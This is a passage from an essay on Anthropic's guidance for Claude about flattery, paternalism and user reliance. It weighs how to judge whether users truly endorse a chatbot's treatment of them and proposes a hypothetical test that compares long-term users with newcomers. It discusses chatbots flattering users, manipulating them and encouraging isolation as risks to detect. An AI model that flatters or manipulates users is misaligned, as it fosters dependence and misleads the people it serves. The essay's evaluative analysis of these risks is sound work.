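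This judge is close to the informed self and has the same weakness, since a reader whose taste has changed may endorse the change. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be a good presence in someone's life. People often see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Like Hume's test of time, this standard relies on what many people have learned over a long period. It counts against flattery even if Ann, on reflection, would be happy to be flattered.

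Paternalism is on the list too, so it isn't obvious what Claude should do if Ann understands the effects of praise and asks for plenty of it anyway. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgment to setting strict rules, and they acknowledge that this makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They also want people to leave a conversation "feeling better off", but flattery can produce that feeling. They do add that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and that people return to such friends because they provide value, not out of compulsion.

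Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to the document, and promise that Anthropic will be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Readers of those reports have to trust the company's own tests unless outsiders can repeat them. A tester could use a rubric like OpenAI's to catch an inflated compliment in a single answer, but would have to ask the user whether she would endorse months of reliance.

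A tester could show a plain summary of how a chatbot treats its users, including how often it praises their work and how it responds when they mention their friends, to people who have used it for six months and people who have never used it, and ask whether they endorse that treatment. Suppose 80% of the long-term users do, but only 30% of the others. The tester could then have the long-term users stop for three months and ask them again. If their endorsement falls back towards 30%, it probably depended on habit. If it stays at 80%, they may have learned something about the chatbot that newcomers don't know, or it may have changed them permanently. Asking what they endorse "on reflection" wouldn't separate these two explanations.
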